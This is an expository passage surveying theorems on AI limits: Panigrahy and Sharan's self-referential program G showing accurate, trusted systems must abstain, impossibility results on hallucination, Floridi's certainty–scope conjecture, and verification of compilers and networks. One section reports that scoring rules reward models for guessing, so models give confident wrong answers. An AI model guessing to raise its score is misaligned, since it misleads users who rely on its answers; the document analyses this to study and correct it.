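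A bound on average error doesn't show which inputs the classifier gets wrong, and it may no longer hold if the source of the data changes. A classifier can also meet the bound and still do badly, because the bound is the training error plus a small margin, and the training error may be high. Sterkenburg and Grünwald argue that this is the right kind of guarantee to ask for. On their account, a standard learning algorithm takes as input both the data and a class of candidate rules that someone has chosen for the problem. Theorists can prove that the algorithm does about as well as possible relative to that class. No theorem about the algorithm can establish whether the class contains a good rule, because that depends on the problem.

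## Can a system that is never wrong match human reasoning?

The sequences that only a complex predictor can learn take so long to compute that they are unlikely to come up in practice. Panigrahy and Sharan found a much simpler hard case, a program only a few lines long. A person who makes one assumption can work out in a minute that the program finishes. They use it to prove that no system can be accurate, trusted by some group of people, and capable of human-level reasoning all at once.

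Panigrahy works at Google Research and Sharan at the University of Southern California. They released a preprint in September 2025, and the final version appeared in June 2026 in the proceedings of a Harvard conference, the *7th Symposium on Foundations of Responsible Computing*.

### The four definitions

An AI system, in the paper's sense, takes an instance of a task and either solves it or abstains. It may make random choices, so it can answer on some runs and abstain on others. It doesn't have to prove its answers.

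An accurate system may abstain but has no chance of giving a wrong answer. A set of people *H* trusts the system if everyone in *H* assumes it is accurate, whether or not it is.

A human-level reasoning system has a nonzero probability of solving each task instance for which a human can give a solution and prove it correct.

These definitions classify some familiar systems oddly. The paper's main task is to decide whether a program is "well-behaved", meaning that it finishes on every input. A checker that decides by tossing a coin has a 50% chance of being right about any program, so it is a human-level reasoning system for this task, though it isn't accurate. An ordinary language model is similar. It picks each word at random from a distribution that gives every word at least a tiny probability, unless the developers cut off the unlikely ones, so it has some chance of answering correctly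 about any program and some chance of answering incorrectly. The theorem only constrains systems that never err, so we learn nothing new about such a model from it.

### A program that reverses the answer

Call the system *A*. Suppose for now that *A* always finishes and always gives the same answer to the same question, as a language model would with a time limit and its randomness switched off. Panigrahy and Sharan write a program around it that they call Gödel_program, or *G* for short:

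```
program G:
    if A(G) = "well-behaved":
        loop forever
    else:
        stop
```

*G* contains a copy of *A* and runs it on *G*'s own text, which *G* can reconstruct by a standard programming trick. *A* has three possible outputs.

| Output of *A* about *G* | What *G* does | Is *A* wrong? |
|---|---|---|
| "well-behaved" | loops forever | yes |
| "not well-behaved" | stops | yes |
| "don't know" | stops | no |

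An accurate *A* has to abstain, and because it abstains, *G* stops. So far this is Turing's argument with "don't know" added. The paper adds a person who assumes that *A* is accurate. That person can cross out the first two rows of the table and conclude that *G* stops, which is a provably correct solution, at least if the assumption is allowed as part of the proof. *A* never gives that solution, so *A* is not a human-level reasoning system.

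### Systems that guess or never answer

If *A* is randomized or can run forever, *G* might never get past its first line. The full proof therefore uses a trace instead of running *A*. A trace is a step-by-step record of one possible run of *A* on some program, including any random choices.

The new version of *G* takes two inputs, a program *P* and a supposed trace *T*. It checks whether every step of *T* is one that *A* could take on input *P*. If the trace is invalid or doesn't end in "well-behaved", *G* outputs 0 and stops. Otherwise, *G* runs *P* on the pair (*P*, *T*) and outputs "Not" followed by *P*'s output.

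If *A* is accurate, this *G* always finishes. Checking a finite record takes finite time, and *G* runs *P* only when *A* can output that *P* is well-behaved, in which case *P* finishes on every input.

But *A* cannot output "well-behaved" about *G*. If it could, that run would have a trace, and we could give *G* its own text and that trace as inputs. *G* would then have to output "Not" followed by its own output on the same inputs, which is impossible because no finite text equals itself with "Not" added at the front. The argument rules out any nonzero probability of *A* giving this answer, because even an answer it gives once in a trillion runs has a trace.

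This last step requires *A* to be accurate, though Panigrahy and Sharan state it as if it held for every *A*. If *A* can make mistakes, *G* may call itself forever without producing an output. *A* is then wrong about *G*, but there is no contradiction. The theorem still holds because it assumes that *A* is accurate.

### How much work does trust do?

In the simple version, trust isn't necessary, though it makes the proof much shorter. If *A* has a time limit of ten minutes, anyone can run *G* and watch it stop after a little over ten minutes. The record of that run proves that *G* stops, without assuming that *A* is accurate. So for a system that always finishes and doesn't use randomness, accuracy alone rules out human-level reasoning, provided that a computer's record counts as a human's proof.

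Trust matters more in a variant where *A* takes a program and an input, and outputs "halts", "does not halt" or "don't know". This time the program stops if *A* outputs "does not halt" about it, and loops forever otherwise. The program can stop only if *A* is wrong, so if *A* is accurate, the program loops forever and *A* never gives the correct answer, "does not halt".

Suppose *A* searches through all the proofs of a formal system such as ZF (the standard set theory) until it finds one that settles the question. When *A* is given this program, the search never ends. Nobody can learn that by watching the search, since one that has failed for a year might succeed tomorrow. But someone who assumes *A* is accurate can tell straight away that the program will run forever.

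The same example suggests how a system could be accurate and human-level without being trusted. If ZF proves only true statements about which programs halt, the proof searcher is accurate. If every proof that people ever accept can be written in ZF, it is also human-level. Both can hold only if nobody assumes that ZF's proofs about programs are right, because anyone who does can solve an instance that the searcher cannot. It would be strange for mathematicians not to assume this, since people who accept a proof normally believe its conclusion.

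### Planning, and searches with a time limit

A planning problem consists of a start state, a goal state, a set of moves, and a program that computes where each move leads. The task is to find a sequence of moves that reaches the goal or prove that none exists. Panigrahy and Sharan turn the halting question into a planning problem by treating each stage of a program's run as a state and each computing step as a move. The goal is a state in which the program has stopped. For the program that halts if *A* outputs "does not halt", an accurate *A* abstains, while people who trust *A* can prove that no plan reaches the goal.

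They also give a version in which a plan exists but *A* cannot find it, though this version requires *A* to finish on every input. Both versions are planning problems only in a formal sense, because every state has just one possible next state and the planner never has to choose.

A computer can always solve a finite problem by brute force, but the theorem can still show that solving it is slow. Graph reachability is the problem of whether a path leads from one point in a network to another. In the paper's version, a program lists the neighbours of any given point, so a few lines of code can describe an enormous network.

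Suppose the time limit *T* is one billion steps, and a program runs *A* to check whether the program itself halts within that limit. If *A* outputs "does not halt in given time limit", the program stops at once. Otherwise, it loops forever. If *A* gives that output after a million steps, the program stops a few steps later, well inside the limit, so *A* is wrong. *A* can safely give this answer only when the limit has almost run out. If *A* runs for at most *T* − *c* steps, where *c* is a small constant that covers the program's other steps, an accurate *A* must output "don't know".

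Someone who trusts *A* has a very short proof. The program can stop only if *A* outputs that it won't stop within a billion steps. Since *A* is accurate, that output would be true, so the program cannot stop within a billion steps. The proof for any other limit is the same length, apart from the digits of the number. In the network, each point is a stage of the run, linked to the next stage. The question is then whether a path leads from the start to a point where the program has stopped.

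An ordinary processor runs a billion steps in about a second, so *A* could wait out a limit of that size. At the same speed, a limit of 10¹⁸ steps would take about 30 years. A companion result assumes that *A* always finishes within *T* steps. It shows that some program provably halts within *T* + *c* steps, but *A* can never output that it does. This is equivalent to a network containing a path that *A* cannot report.

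Logicians have studied a similar gap in formal systems. For a formal system *S* and a number *n*, one can state that no proof of length *n* in *S* ends in a contradiction. If we add the axiom "*S* is consistent", this statement has a short proof for every *n*. *Incompleteness in the finite domain* (2016) explains that without the axiom, *S*'s own proofs of the statement have to get longer as *n* grows. For a large class of systems with finitely many axioms, they grow no faster than some fixed power of *n*. The extra axiom, like a person's trust in *A*, replaces a long check with a short argument.

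### Harmless programs

Panigrahy and Sharan extend the theorem to any semantic property that some programs have and others lack, which is also the condition in Rice's theorem. One of their examples is harmlessness, which means that a program never enters a state listed in advance as harmful, such as one in which it deletes a user's files.

Given one harmless program and one harmful program, we can write a third that runs *A* on its own text. The third program behaves like the harmful one if *A* certifies it as harmless, and like the harmless one if *A* doesn't. An accurate *A* cannot certify the third program, because doing so would make it harmful, so the third program is harmless. People who trust *A* can prove this, but *A* cannot output that answer.

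This proof assumes that *A* finishes on every input and never enters the harmful states itself. If *A* deleted files whenever it ran, every program that called it would be harmful too. *A* does not certify a particular harmless program, but it never certifies a harmful one. For a safety check, rejecting a harmless program is usually less serious than passing a harmful one.

### A calibrated system has a similar problem

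Section 5 of the paper allows *A* to be uncertain. It requires calibration instead of accuracy, but in a much stricter sense than forecasters use. Suppose *A* answers "halts" in a fraction *p* of its runs on some program and input. If *p* is above zero, the program's true probability of halting must lie between *p* − 0.25 and *p* + 0.25. The same goes for "does not halt". This must hold for each program separately, not just on average over many programs. A forecaster who gives every program a 63% chance of halting would therefore fail on any program that is certain to halt.

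The program that causes trouble runs *A* on its own text many times. It then uses a standard statistical procedure, with at most a 1% chance of error, to determine whether *A* outputs "halts" more or less often than a fair coin lands heads. The program loops forever if the result is "more often" and stops if it is "less often".

Suppose *A* outputs "halts" in 80% of runs. The program then halts with probability at most 1%, but calibration requires at least 55%. If *A* outputs "halts" in 30% of runs, the program halts with probability at least 99%, but calibration allows at most 55%. At exactly 50%, the procedure usually can't decide and never finishes, so the program halts with probability at most 10%, which is again too low. The only value left is zero, so a calibrated *A* that always finishes never outputs "halts" about this program, even though the program halts with probability at least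 99%. Anyone who trusts *A* to be calibrated can prove this.

Panigrahy and Sharan conclude that *A* abstains every time. Their proof doesn't fully establish this, because it omits the answer "does not halt". The true probability of not halting is at most 1%, and the tolerance is 25 percentage points, so under their definition *A* could output "does not halt" in up to 26% of runs. Even so, *A* never gives the right answer.

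A more flexible standard allows a reasoner to assign sensible probabilities to statements about itself. *Logical Induction* (2016) describes a reasoner that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and revises them daily. One such statement is "on day *n*, the reasoner gives this statement a probability below 80%", which is true if the reasoner's probability is below 80% and false otherwise. The reasoner's probabilities for these statements approach 80% as *n* grows, so it doesn't have to abstain. It would still fail the stricter test whenever the statement was false, because 80% is far from zero.

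### Who can solve the problem that the system can't?

The human in the theorem has a proof that *G* stops if *A* is accurate. To conclude that *G* stops, the human has to know that *A* is accurate, but the theorem only requires people to assume it, which is a lot to assume about an infinite class of programs. If people trust *A* because of testing, the conclusion is no more certain than the tests. If their trust is misplaced and *A* outputs "well-behaved", they can follow the same reasoning and conclude that *G* stops, when in fact it loops forever. I think most mathematicians would call this a conditional proof, which is weaker than the "provably correct solution" that the definition of human-level reasoning seems to require.

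*A* can have the conditional proof too. Nothing in the theorem prevents it from abstaining and printing a note that *G* stops if *A* is accurate. It just can't give "well-behaved" as its official answer. Telling *A* to assume its own accuracy doesn't help, because *G* would still turn that answer into a mistake. (Löb's theorem is a more general limit on self-trust of this kind.)

However, another machine can give the answer. Let *B* be a copy of *A* with one extra rule that outputs "well-behaved" when the input is *G*. If *A* is accurate, so is *B*, and *B* solves the instance that *A* can't. The programmer who writes the rule assumes that *A* is accurate, as does the human in the theorem. The gap is therefore between a system and any person or program that relies on its accuracy.

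A person who never makes false claims can also be unable to state a truth that others can state. Suppose a machine loops forever if Alice types "it will stop" within ten minutes, and stops otherwise. If Alice never makes a false claim, she cannot type this in that time, so the machine will stop. Her friend Bob, who trusts her, can tell this to anyone who asks. Alice may well have worked it out too, but typing it within the ten minutes would make it false.

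The obstacle is specific to the text of *G*. Suppose we write a second program, with different text, that also runs *A* on the text of *G* and then does exactly what *G* does. *A* can correctly output "well-behaved" for this copy, because the copy's behavior doesn't depend on what *A* outputs about it. An accurate system may therefore abstain on one program and give the right answer about another that behaves identically.

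### The authors' replies

Panigrahy and Sharan anticipate the move from *A* to *B*. They write that someone could train a successor to handle *G*, but the successor would have its own version of *G*, and so would every system after it. This is right, so no patch produces an accurate system that can solve every instance. But a different accurate system can solve the instance that a given one can't, so the argument doesn't produce a problem that every machine fails.

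They also accept that their results concern worst cases and that an accurate, trusted system could still solve a vast number of interesting instances. They compare this with the theorems of Gödel and Turing, which also concern worst cases and still identified real limits. The comparison is mathematically fair, but whether the limit matters in practice depends on how often a system would encounter a program like *G*.

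They speculate that calls from a program to the AI system checking it "may not be implausible" once systems are general-purpose. Plenty of software already calls language models, so a model may well have to check code that uses the same model. But a call alone causes no difficulty. A program that runs *A* on its own text, prints the answer and stops is well-behaved whatever *A* outputs, provided *A* always finishes. The difficulty arises only when a program does the opposite of what *A* outputs about it, and it is hard to think of a reason to write such a program except to make *A* abstain.

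Their definition of human-level reasoning nevertheless gives that one abstention as much weight as a thousand ordinary failures. They defend it with an analogy to chess, arguing that if most players could provably solve certain positions and a supposedly human-level system struggled with them, the system would arguably not be human-level. They acknowledge that advanced chess engines struggle with some positions that experts find fairly easy, and they attribute this to the engines being narrow. Yet those engines beat the best human players, and the definition has no way to express that a system can struggle with a few positions and still be far stronger than any person overall.

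The conflict disappears if "human-level" means doing at least as well as people on nearly all the problems they actually face, because a system could then abstain on *G* and still be accurate and trusted. Relaxing accuracy helps less. A system allowed occasional mistakes may answer the question about *G*, but if it always finishes and doesn't use randomness, any answer it gives will be wrong.

Panigrahy and Sharan claim only that, for each accurate and trusted system, there are instances that humans can solve and the system can't. In reply to the objection that people are error-prone and have limited time and memory, they say they aren't claiming that humans are better reasoners overall. They also distinguish their theorem from the Lucas–Penrose argument that Gödel's work implies no machine can match the human mind.

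### What changed between the versions

The first version of the paper had a more ambitious title, *Limitations on Safe, Trusted, Artificial General Intelligence*. There, Panigrahy and Sharan used "safe" for what they now call accurate and "AGI" for what they now call human-level reasoning. A system that gave correct instructions for making a poison would have counted as safe, since it made no false claims. Abstaining on *G* would have kept a system from counting as AGI, even if it outperformed people at almost everything.

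They later renamed both properties, specified whose trust they meant, and proved the result about other semantic properties, which had been only a conjecture. The basic argument stayed the same. The new title describes it better, but readers who take "human-level" in its everyday sense may still expect a larger shortfall than a system having to abstain on a few lines of code about itself.

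## Must a system that answers everything sometimes be wrong?

An accurate system, in Panigrahy and Sharan's sense, can always avoid a mistake by answering "don't know". But most people who ask a chatbot a question want an answer, and their questions cover many subjects. *Hallucinations and How to Mitigate Them* (Horokh and Rizzo, 2026), notes on a lecture by the OpenAI researcher Adam Kalai, defines a hallucination as false information output by a language model. Several researchers have tried to prove that a model with a wide enough range must hallucinate. Some of their theorems are about whether errors ever occur and others are about how often, and a user could use only the second kind to judge how far to trust an answer.

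### Floridi's certainty–scope conjecture

The philosopher Luciano Floridi has made the most sweeping claim, though as a conjecture and not a theorem. Floridi (2025), in *A Conjecture on a Fundamental Trade-Off between Certainty and Scope*, contrasts symbolic AI, which applies explicit rules, with generative AI, which learns from huge amounts of data. Symbolic systems can come with proofs of correctness but need tidy, fully formalised inputs. Generative systems accept photographs and prose, but their developers can offer only statistical guarantees. Floridi suspects that no system can have both advantages, and he expresses this as an inequality:

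C(M) × S(M) ≤ k

Here M is the system, and k is a constant between 0 and 1 that is the same for every "sufficiently expressive" system. The certainty C(M) is 1 minus the probability of error on the system's worst input. The scope S(M) is the Kolmogorov complexity of the set of possible inputs plus that of the set of possible outputs. A system with perfect certainty could then have a scope of at most k, and any system with a larger scope would make some errors that training could not remove.

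Floridi gives a calculator for single-digit numbers as an example of high certainty and low scope, and GPT-4 as an example of the reverse. He recommends combining the two types of system. For instance, a self-driving car could have a formally verified braking controller and a neural network that interprets the camera images. He also thinks regulators who demand zero accidents on open roads are probably asking for the impossible.

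He supports the conjecture with four bodies of work. In logic-based AI, more expressive languages make reasoning slower or undecidable. The no-free-lunch theorems rule out a learner that is best at everything. The halting problem and Rice's theorem limit what anyone can verify. In learning theory, a system needs more examples to reach a low error rate when what it has to learn is more complex.

None of this implies the inequality. Learning theory arguably counts against it, because a broader learner needs more examples but breadth doesn't impose a minimum error rate. Floridi doesn't claim to have a proof. If he had to bet, he would say the trade-off is an "empirical regularity".

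### Objections to the two measures

Generoso Immediato, who has worked on autonomous transport, replied within months in *Epistemic Trade-Off* (2025). He objected that no algorithm computes Kolmogorov complexity, so an engineer cannot calculate a system's scope or check whether the system obeys the inequality. He added that certainty and scope depend on the people and surroundings a system works with, not just on the machine. He was responding to an earlier version of the formula, 1 − C(M) × S(M) ≥ k, which also sets an upper limit on the product. He concluded that nobody could prove or disprove the conjecture.

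Five months later he published a disproof, *No Universal Hyperbola* (Immediato, 2025). He gets around the incomputability by counting short programs, as in the proof that most strings have no short description. The count shows that sets of any desired complexity exist. He then takes a very complex set as the possible outputs, chooses an arbitrary specification, and defines the system as a table of the right answers. This system has a certainty of 1, and its scope can be as large as we like.

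For example, if a telephone directory lists a million random ten-digit numbers, the set of numbers alone almost certainly has a complexity of more than 14 million bits. A program that looks up names in the directory never makes a mistake, but under the conjecture its scope would have to be less than one bit.

Immediato also shows that much worse systems break the inequality. In the most common version of Kolmogorov complexity, every set has a complexity of at least 1 bit, so the scope is always at least 2. Any system that is right at least half the time on its worst input therefore has a product of at least 1, which is more than k. A system that answers yes-or-no questions by tossing a coin is thus a counterexample to the conjecture.

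Floridi could reply that directories and coins aren't "sufficiently expressive", but he doesn't define the phrase precisely, so that reply is hard to assess. Immediato argues that a definition excluding finite tables would also exclude the symbolic systems that motivated the conjecture.

The two measures also don't capture what Floridi wants them to. Kolmogorov complexity measures how long a description a set needs, not how much the set contains. "Every string of up to a million characters" is a short description of a set that includes practically every question people have typed into a chatbot. By this measure, GPT-4 may have a smaller scope than the telephone directory. The certainty measure gives a deterministic system that is wrong about one input in a trillion a score of 0, the same as a system that is wrong about everything.

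So broad systems may still be harder to make reliable, even though the formula has been disproved. To test this, we need better definitions of breadth and error.

### A ground truth built to contradict the model

A model could be called general if it can learn any computable function from examples. Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024), in *Hallucination is Inevitable*, prove that no language model is general in this sense. They treat a model as a program that always finishes and returns a string. A "ground truth" function *f* gives the single correct output for every input, and the model trains on examples of *f*, one after another. The model hallucinates with respect to *f* if, however many examples it has seen, its output still differs from that of *f* on some input.

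The proof works like Legg's contrary sequence. We can number all possible questions and the states that the model passes through as it trains. We then define the correct answer to each question as something other than what the state with the same number answers. Every state therefore gets at least one question wrong, and *f* is computable, as Legg's sequence is. The same method works for any list of models that a program can generate.

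Xu and colleagues also strengthen the result. If the correct answer to question *i* differs from the answers of all states up to state *i*, then each state is wrong about all questions from some point on.

But question 4 might be "What is 2 + 2?". If state 4 answers "4", the correct answer according to *f* has to be something else, perhaps "5", so the model's answer counts as a hallucination even though the sum is right. This can happen because the theorem is about learning arbitrary rules, including ones that contradict arithmetic.

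Xu and colleagues nevertheless conclude that nobody can eliminate hallucination from real models, because their formal world is "a part of the real world". This doesn't follow from their proof, which shows only that for each model there is some function it cannot learn. The proof constructs that function by changing the model's answers, whereas people ask chatbots about things like arithmetic and geography. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) repeats the diagonal argument and concedes that the argument assumes a ground truth defined outside the set of models.

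Their list of tasks that would take current models too long is more concrete. One task is to print every string of *n* letters in a two-letter alphabet. For *n* = 50 there are more than a quadrillion strings, and no existing model could print them all. A person couldn't either, and a sensible model would decline to try.

Xu and colleagues acknowledge two gaps in the theorem. It doesn't apply to a model that uses a database or a calculator, because these give the model information about *f* that isn't in its training examples. A model can also avoid hallucinating by always abstaining. But if it answers even one question outside its training data, some *f* makes that answer wrong, just as either label for the unseen input C was possible in the no-free-lunch example.

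*Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* (2025) contains a stronger theorem than Xu's, that under a single assignment of acceptable answers, every language model errs on infinitely many inputs. But the probability of meeting one of those inputs can be tiny if the training data are good and plentiful enough.

A system can be wrong about infinitely many questions and still rarely give a wrong answer in use. However often people ask each question, some finite list covers all but one in a million of the questions they ask. A table of correct answers to that list would be wrong at most once in a million uses, even if it were wrong about every question not on the list. The table might be too big to build, and somebody would have to know the answers, but no diagonal argument sets a minimum error rate for the questions people ask.

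### Facts that appear only once

A lower bound on the error rate needs assumptions about which facts come up and how often. Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, consider arbitrary facts, which no rule can predict, such as what a particular person had for lunch last Tuesday. In their setting, the training data are *n* documents drawn independently from the same source. Each document contains at most one such fact, and all the facts are true. False statements of the same kind far outnumber true ones. Statements that don't appear in the training data are all equally likely to be true, and all are expected to come up equally often in future text.

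They also assume that the model is calibrated, in a sense suited to generating text. For all the statements that a calibrated model generates with a given probability, the average frequency in real text equals that probability.

Suppose the training data contains a million documents about lunches, and 200,000 of them report a lunch that no other document mentions. If we removed a document at random, there would be a 20% chance that its lunch appeared nowhere else. So there is also about a 20% chance that the next document will report a lunch that isn't in the training data. This is the Good–Turing estimate, a standard tool in statistics.

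A calibrated model must match real text in this respect, so about 20% of its statements will be about lunches it has never seen. It cannot distinguish the true statements about these lunches from the false ones. If the possible false statements outnumber the true ones by a million to one, almost all of that 20% will be false.

The exact bound holds with probability at least 1 − *δ*:

hallucination rate ≥ (share of facts seen once) − (miscalibration) − 3*r*/*δ* − √(6 ln(6/*δ*)/*n*)

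Here *r* is the ratio of true statements to false ones. With *n* = 1,000,000, *r* = 1/1,000,000 and *δ* = 1%, the last two terms are about 0.03 and 0.62 percentage points. A perfectly calibrated model therefore hallucinates in at least 19.3% of its statements about lunches.

The bound depends heavily on the assumption about how often unseen facts come up. Without it, Kalai and Vempala have to multiply the third term by *n*. In the lunch example, that term becomes 300 instead of 0.0003, which makes the bound useless. *Innovation* (2026) also notes this dependence on the size of the training data.

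A model can escape the bound if it is poorly calibrated. For example, a model that only repeats lunches from its training data never hallucinates. Unseen lunches then make up 0% of its output instead of 20%, so its miscalibration is at least 20 percentage points and the bound falls to zero. Kalai and Vempala write that their result should not be taken to mean that hallucination is inevitable. Developers usually train a model to predict text first, then train it further to behave well. For GPT-4, the further training reduced both hallucination and calibration, although OpenAI measured calibration on a multiple-choice exam, not on generated text.

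The bound also doesn't apply to facts that follow rules, such as sums, or to facts that appear many times. Most published articles are mentioned in several places, so the bound doesn't explain why a model would invent references. Early chatbots were notorious for doing so anyway, and Kalai and Vempala suggest that the models may not have had enough capacity.

*Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (2025) reports experiments on how the three quantities relate in practice. The strength of the relationship varied a lot with the type of model, its capacity and the data, so we shouldn't expect to calculate a chatbot's error rate from a count of rare facts.

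### Generating is at least as hard as judging

Models also make mistakes about things that aren't arbitrary. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) covers these mistakes too, by comparing generating valid statements with judging whether a given statement is valid.

Any language model can serve as a judge. It accepts a statement if its probability of generating that statement is above some threshold, and rejects it otherwise. Test this judge on a mixture in which half the statements come from true text and half are picked evenly from all the possible errors. If there are *V* valid statements and *E* errors, then

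error rate in generating ≥ 2 × (error rate in judging) − *V*/*E* − *c*

where *c* measures how badly calibrated the model is at the threshold.

To prove this, set the threshold at 1/*E*. Suppose the judge wrongly accepts 10% of the errors. The model generates each of these *E*/10 errors with a probability above 1/*E*, so it generates errors more than 10% of the time. The judge also wrongly rejects at most *V* valid statements. The model generates each of these with a probability of at most 1/*E*, so together they make up at most *V*/*E* of its output and at most *V*/*E* + *c* of true text. The judge's error rate is the average over the two halves of the test, so doubling it gives the share of errors it accepts plus the share of true text it rejects, and the inequality follows.

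Suppose a model has to state the birthday of someone whose birthday isn't in its training data. Ignoring leap years, one date is correct and 364 are wrong. If the model guesses every date equally often, each has a probability of 1/365, which is below the threshold of 1/364. The judge therefore rejects every date and is wrong on half of the test. The inequality gives an error rate of at least 1 − 1/364, or 99.7%. The model's actual error rate is 364/365, so the bound is almost exact.

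At the other extreme, spelling is easy to judge, and models rarely misspell words. If a judge is wrong in only 0.5% of cases, the error rate that the inequality forces is at most 1%. The inequality applies to models that imitate text well, and a model could make fewer errors on birthdays by admitting ignorance. But people seldom write "I have no idea when she was born" in the middle of a biography, so a model that only learns to imitate text is unlikely to learn to admit ignorance.

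### Staying valid by covering less

A model can also avoid errors without abstaining, by sticking to things it can safely say. Jon Kleinberg and Sendhil Mullainathan (2024) analyse this in *Language Generation in the Limit* with a game that involves no probabilities. A "language" here is an infinite set of strings. An opponent chooses one language from a known list, which may be infinite, and shows the generator its strings one at a time, eventually showing all of them. After each one, the generator must output a string it hasn't been shown. It wins if, from some point on, all its outputs are valid, meaning that they belong to the chosen language.

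Kleinberg and Mullainathan prove that for every such list, some generator always wins, whichever language the opponent chooses. The generator first crosses out every language that lacks a string the opponent has already shown. A remaining language counts as safe if it lies inside every remaining language before it on the list. At each step, the generator looks further down the list and outputs a new string from the last safe language it finds.

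Only finitely many languages come before the true one. Each of these either contains the whole true language or lacks one of its strings. If it lacks one, the opponent eventually shows that string and the generator crosses the language out. Once all such languages are gone, the true language is safe. Any safe language further down lies inside the true one, so all its strings are valid. The generator therefore wins, even if it never identifies the opponent's language.

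Xu and colleagues require one particular output for each input, whereas here any new valid string is correct. The generator can therefore avoid errors by producing only some of the valid strings. Suppose the strings are whole numbers. In world 1, the even numbers and 1 are valid. World 2 adds 3, and each later world adds the next odd number. In one further world, every whole number is valid. A generator that outputs only new even numbers is never wrong in these worlds, but it leaves out all the valid odd numbers.

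Now suppose we also want breadth. The generator's repertoire is the set of all numbers it might output next. Breadth requires that, from some point on, the repertoire and the numbers already shown together make up exactly the valid numbers.

No generator can do this in all the worlds. The opponent starts by showing numbers from world 1. If the generator can succeed there, its repertoire must at some point contain no odd number above 1. The opponent then shows 3 and continues as if in world 2 until the repertoire contains no odd number above 3, and so on. If this goes on forever, the opponent shows every whole number, so the true world was the further world all along. The generator fails in that world because its repertoire was too narrow again and again.

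Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas (2025), in *On the Limits of Language Generation*, prove that no generator in a large class, including next-word predictors, can combine validity with breadth for most lists of languages. They also find that negative examples help. If the opponent in the number game must also show the invalid numbers, labelled as invalid, the generator can treat every number as valid until it sees an invalid odd number, then drop that number and all larger odd numbers. This works in every world. Human raters who mark a chatbot's answers as false give it some information of this kind.

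Breadth is a strict requirement here, since a generator fails it by leaving out even one valid number. The generator that produces only even numbers still covers half of all whole numbers and makes no errors.

### Conflicts inside one answer

The theorems so far concern what a model can learn. In *On the Fundamental Impossibility of Hallucination Control in Large Language Models*, Karpowicz (2025) studies how a trained model combines what it has learned into an answer. He treats this process as an auction in which the model's components compete to shape the output. Ideally, every relevant component would take part and truthfully report what it knows, and the answer would be the best that their combined knowledge supports, with no more confidence than they supplied. Karpowicz proves that these four properties cannot all hold when the components compete to assert the same fact.

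He gives the example of a question about the outcome of trade talks, where the model has information that the talks took place but not about how they ended. It can give a satisfying but false answer, such as a tariff cut of 15%, or truthfully respond that it lacks this information, which is less satisfying.

One version of the proof uses a theorem about auctions, and another uses Jensen's inequality, a basic fact about averages. For example, suppose two components give the word that actually comes next probabilities of 90% and 10%. A common way to score a forecast is the negative logarithm of this probability, where lower is better. The two scores are 0.11 and 2.30, which average 1.20. The average forecast, 50%, scores 0.69. By Jensen's inequality, the average forecast always scores better than the components do on average, unless the components agree. Karpowicz interprets such differences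 as confidence that did not come from the components.

Karpowicz uses "hallucination" to mean the excess confidence itself, and he acknowledges that an overconfident answer can be correct. So despite its title, the paper does not prove that models must make false statements. He also notes that the size of the excess depends on how one divides the model into components, which makes it hard to treat as a fact about the model. He speculatively compares his result with Gödel's incompleteness theorems, but the proofs do not depend on the comparison.

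### Error rates depend on what developers reward

Some questions have no answer that anyone can find, so a system that receives every possible question must sometimes abstain or risk being wrong. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, which summarizes work by Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, argues that no model will ever answer every question correctly, but that hallucinations aren't inevitable because a model can abstain when uncertain.

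Kalai and his coauthors argue that models still guess because of the way people grade them. The peer-reviewed version of their paper, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), appeared in *Nature* in May. Many tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "don't know". A model that guesses an unknown birthday scores 1/365 of a point on average, whereas one that admits ignorance scores zero. Developers who train models to do well on such tests are therefore training them to guess when they don't know the answer.

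The remedy is to deduct points for errors and announce the penalty in advance. If a correct answer adds one point and a wrong answer subtracts nine, guessing raises the expected score only when the model is more than 90% sure. SV-COMP already scores program checkers this way, with a harsher penalty.

Recent figures suggest that developers have a lot of control over the error rate. AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge by the company Artificial Analysis, measures accuracy and a "hallucination rate". The hallucination rate is the number of wrong answers as a share of all questions the model did not answer correctly, including those it answered in part or declined to answer. According to the website Live in the Future, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview all had an accuracy of about 57%, but their hallucination rates were 86%, 36% and 50% respectively.

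These percentages apply only to the 43% of questions that each model failed to answer correctly. GPT-5.5 therefore gave wrong answers to about 37% of all the questions, Gemini to about 21%, and Claude to about 15%. The figures are second-hand and approximate, and all three companies have since announced newer models. Still, GPT-5.5 was wrong more than twice as often as Claude, although all three models answered about the same number of questions correctly. They would tie on a test that counts only right answers, but if the test deducted one point for each wrong answer, GPT-5.5 would score roughly 20 out of 100, Gemini 36, and Claude 42.

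## Can a learned system be proved correct?

A model's error rate comes from testing it on a sample of questions, whereas a proof of correctness covers every input, including those nobody thought to test. Such proofs exist for a compiler, the core of an operating system and small neural networks. Nobody has one for a chatbot, because chatbots are too big for current methods and there is no exact specification for them to meet.

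### What Rice's theorem leaves open

Rice's theorem implies that no algorithm can correctly decide a semantic property such as "never deletes a file" for every program. But engineers who want a guarantee usually care about one program, and they can often choose how to write it.

Programmers can look for a proof about a program they already have, or restrict themselves to programs that are easy to verify. For example, in a language where every loop repeats a number of times fixed before it starts, all programs finish, so nobody needs a halting checker. Programmers can also write the program and its proof together, changing any line of code that makes the proof too hard.

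Xavier Leroy and his colleagues took this last route with CompCert, a compiler for the C programming language. They used the proof checker Coq to prove that CompCert meets its specification, which is that the machine instructions it produces do what the source program does. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011), in *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, later tested CompCert and other compilers on random programs. Every compiler mistranslated some of them. CompCert's mistranslations came from parts that the proof didn't cover, and six years of processor time found none in the proved parts.

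Such proofs take a lot of work. Klein and colleagues (2009) report in *seL4* that verifying an operating-system kernel with 8,700 lines of C took about 20 person-years, including building the tools. They could adapt the kernel to suit the proof. A neural network's weights are set by training, so anyone who wants a proof about a trained network usually has to take the network as it is.

### Checking a fixed neural network

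A simple neural network does a fixed amount of arithmetic and stops. If its input is *L* bits long, a checker could run the network on all 2ᴸ inputs and compare each output with the specification, as Melo, Máximo and colleagues point out in *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (2025). Whether the network meets its specification is therefore decidable, but there are usually too many inputs to check. A network that takes just five 32-bit numbers has 2¹⁶⁰ possible inputs, or about 1.5 × 10⁴⁸.

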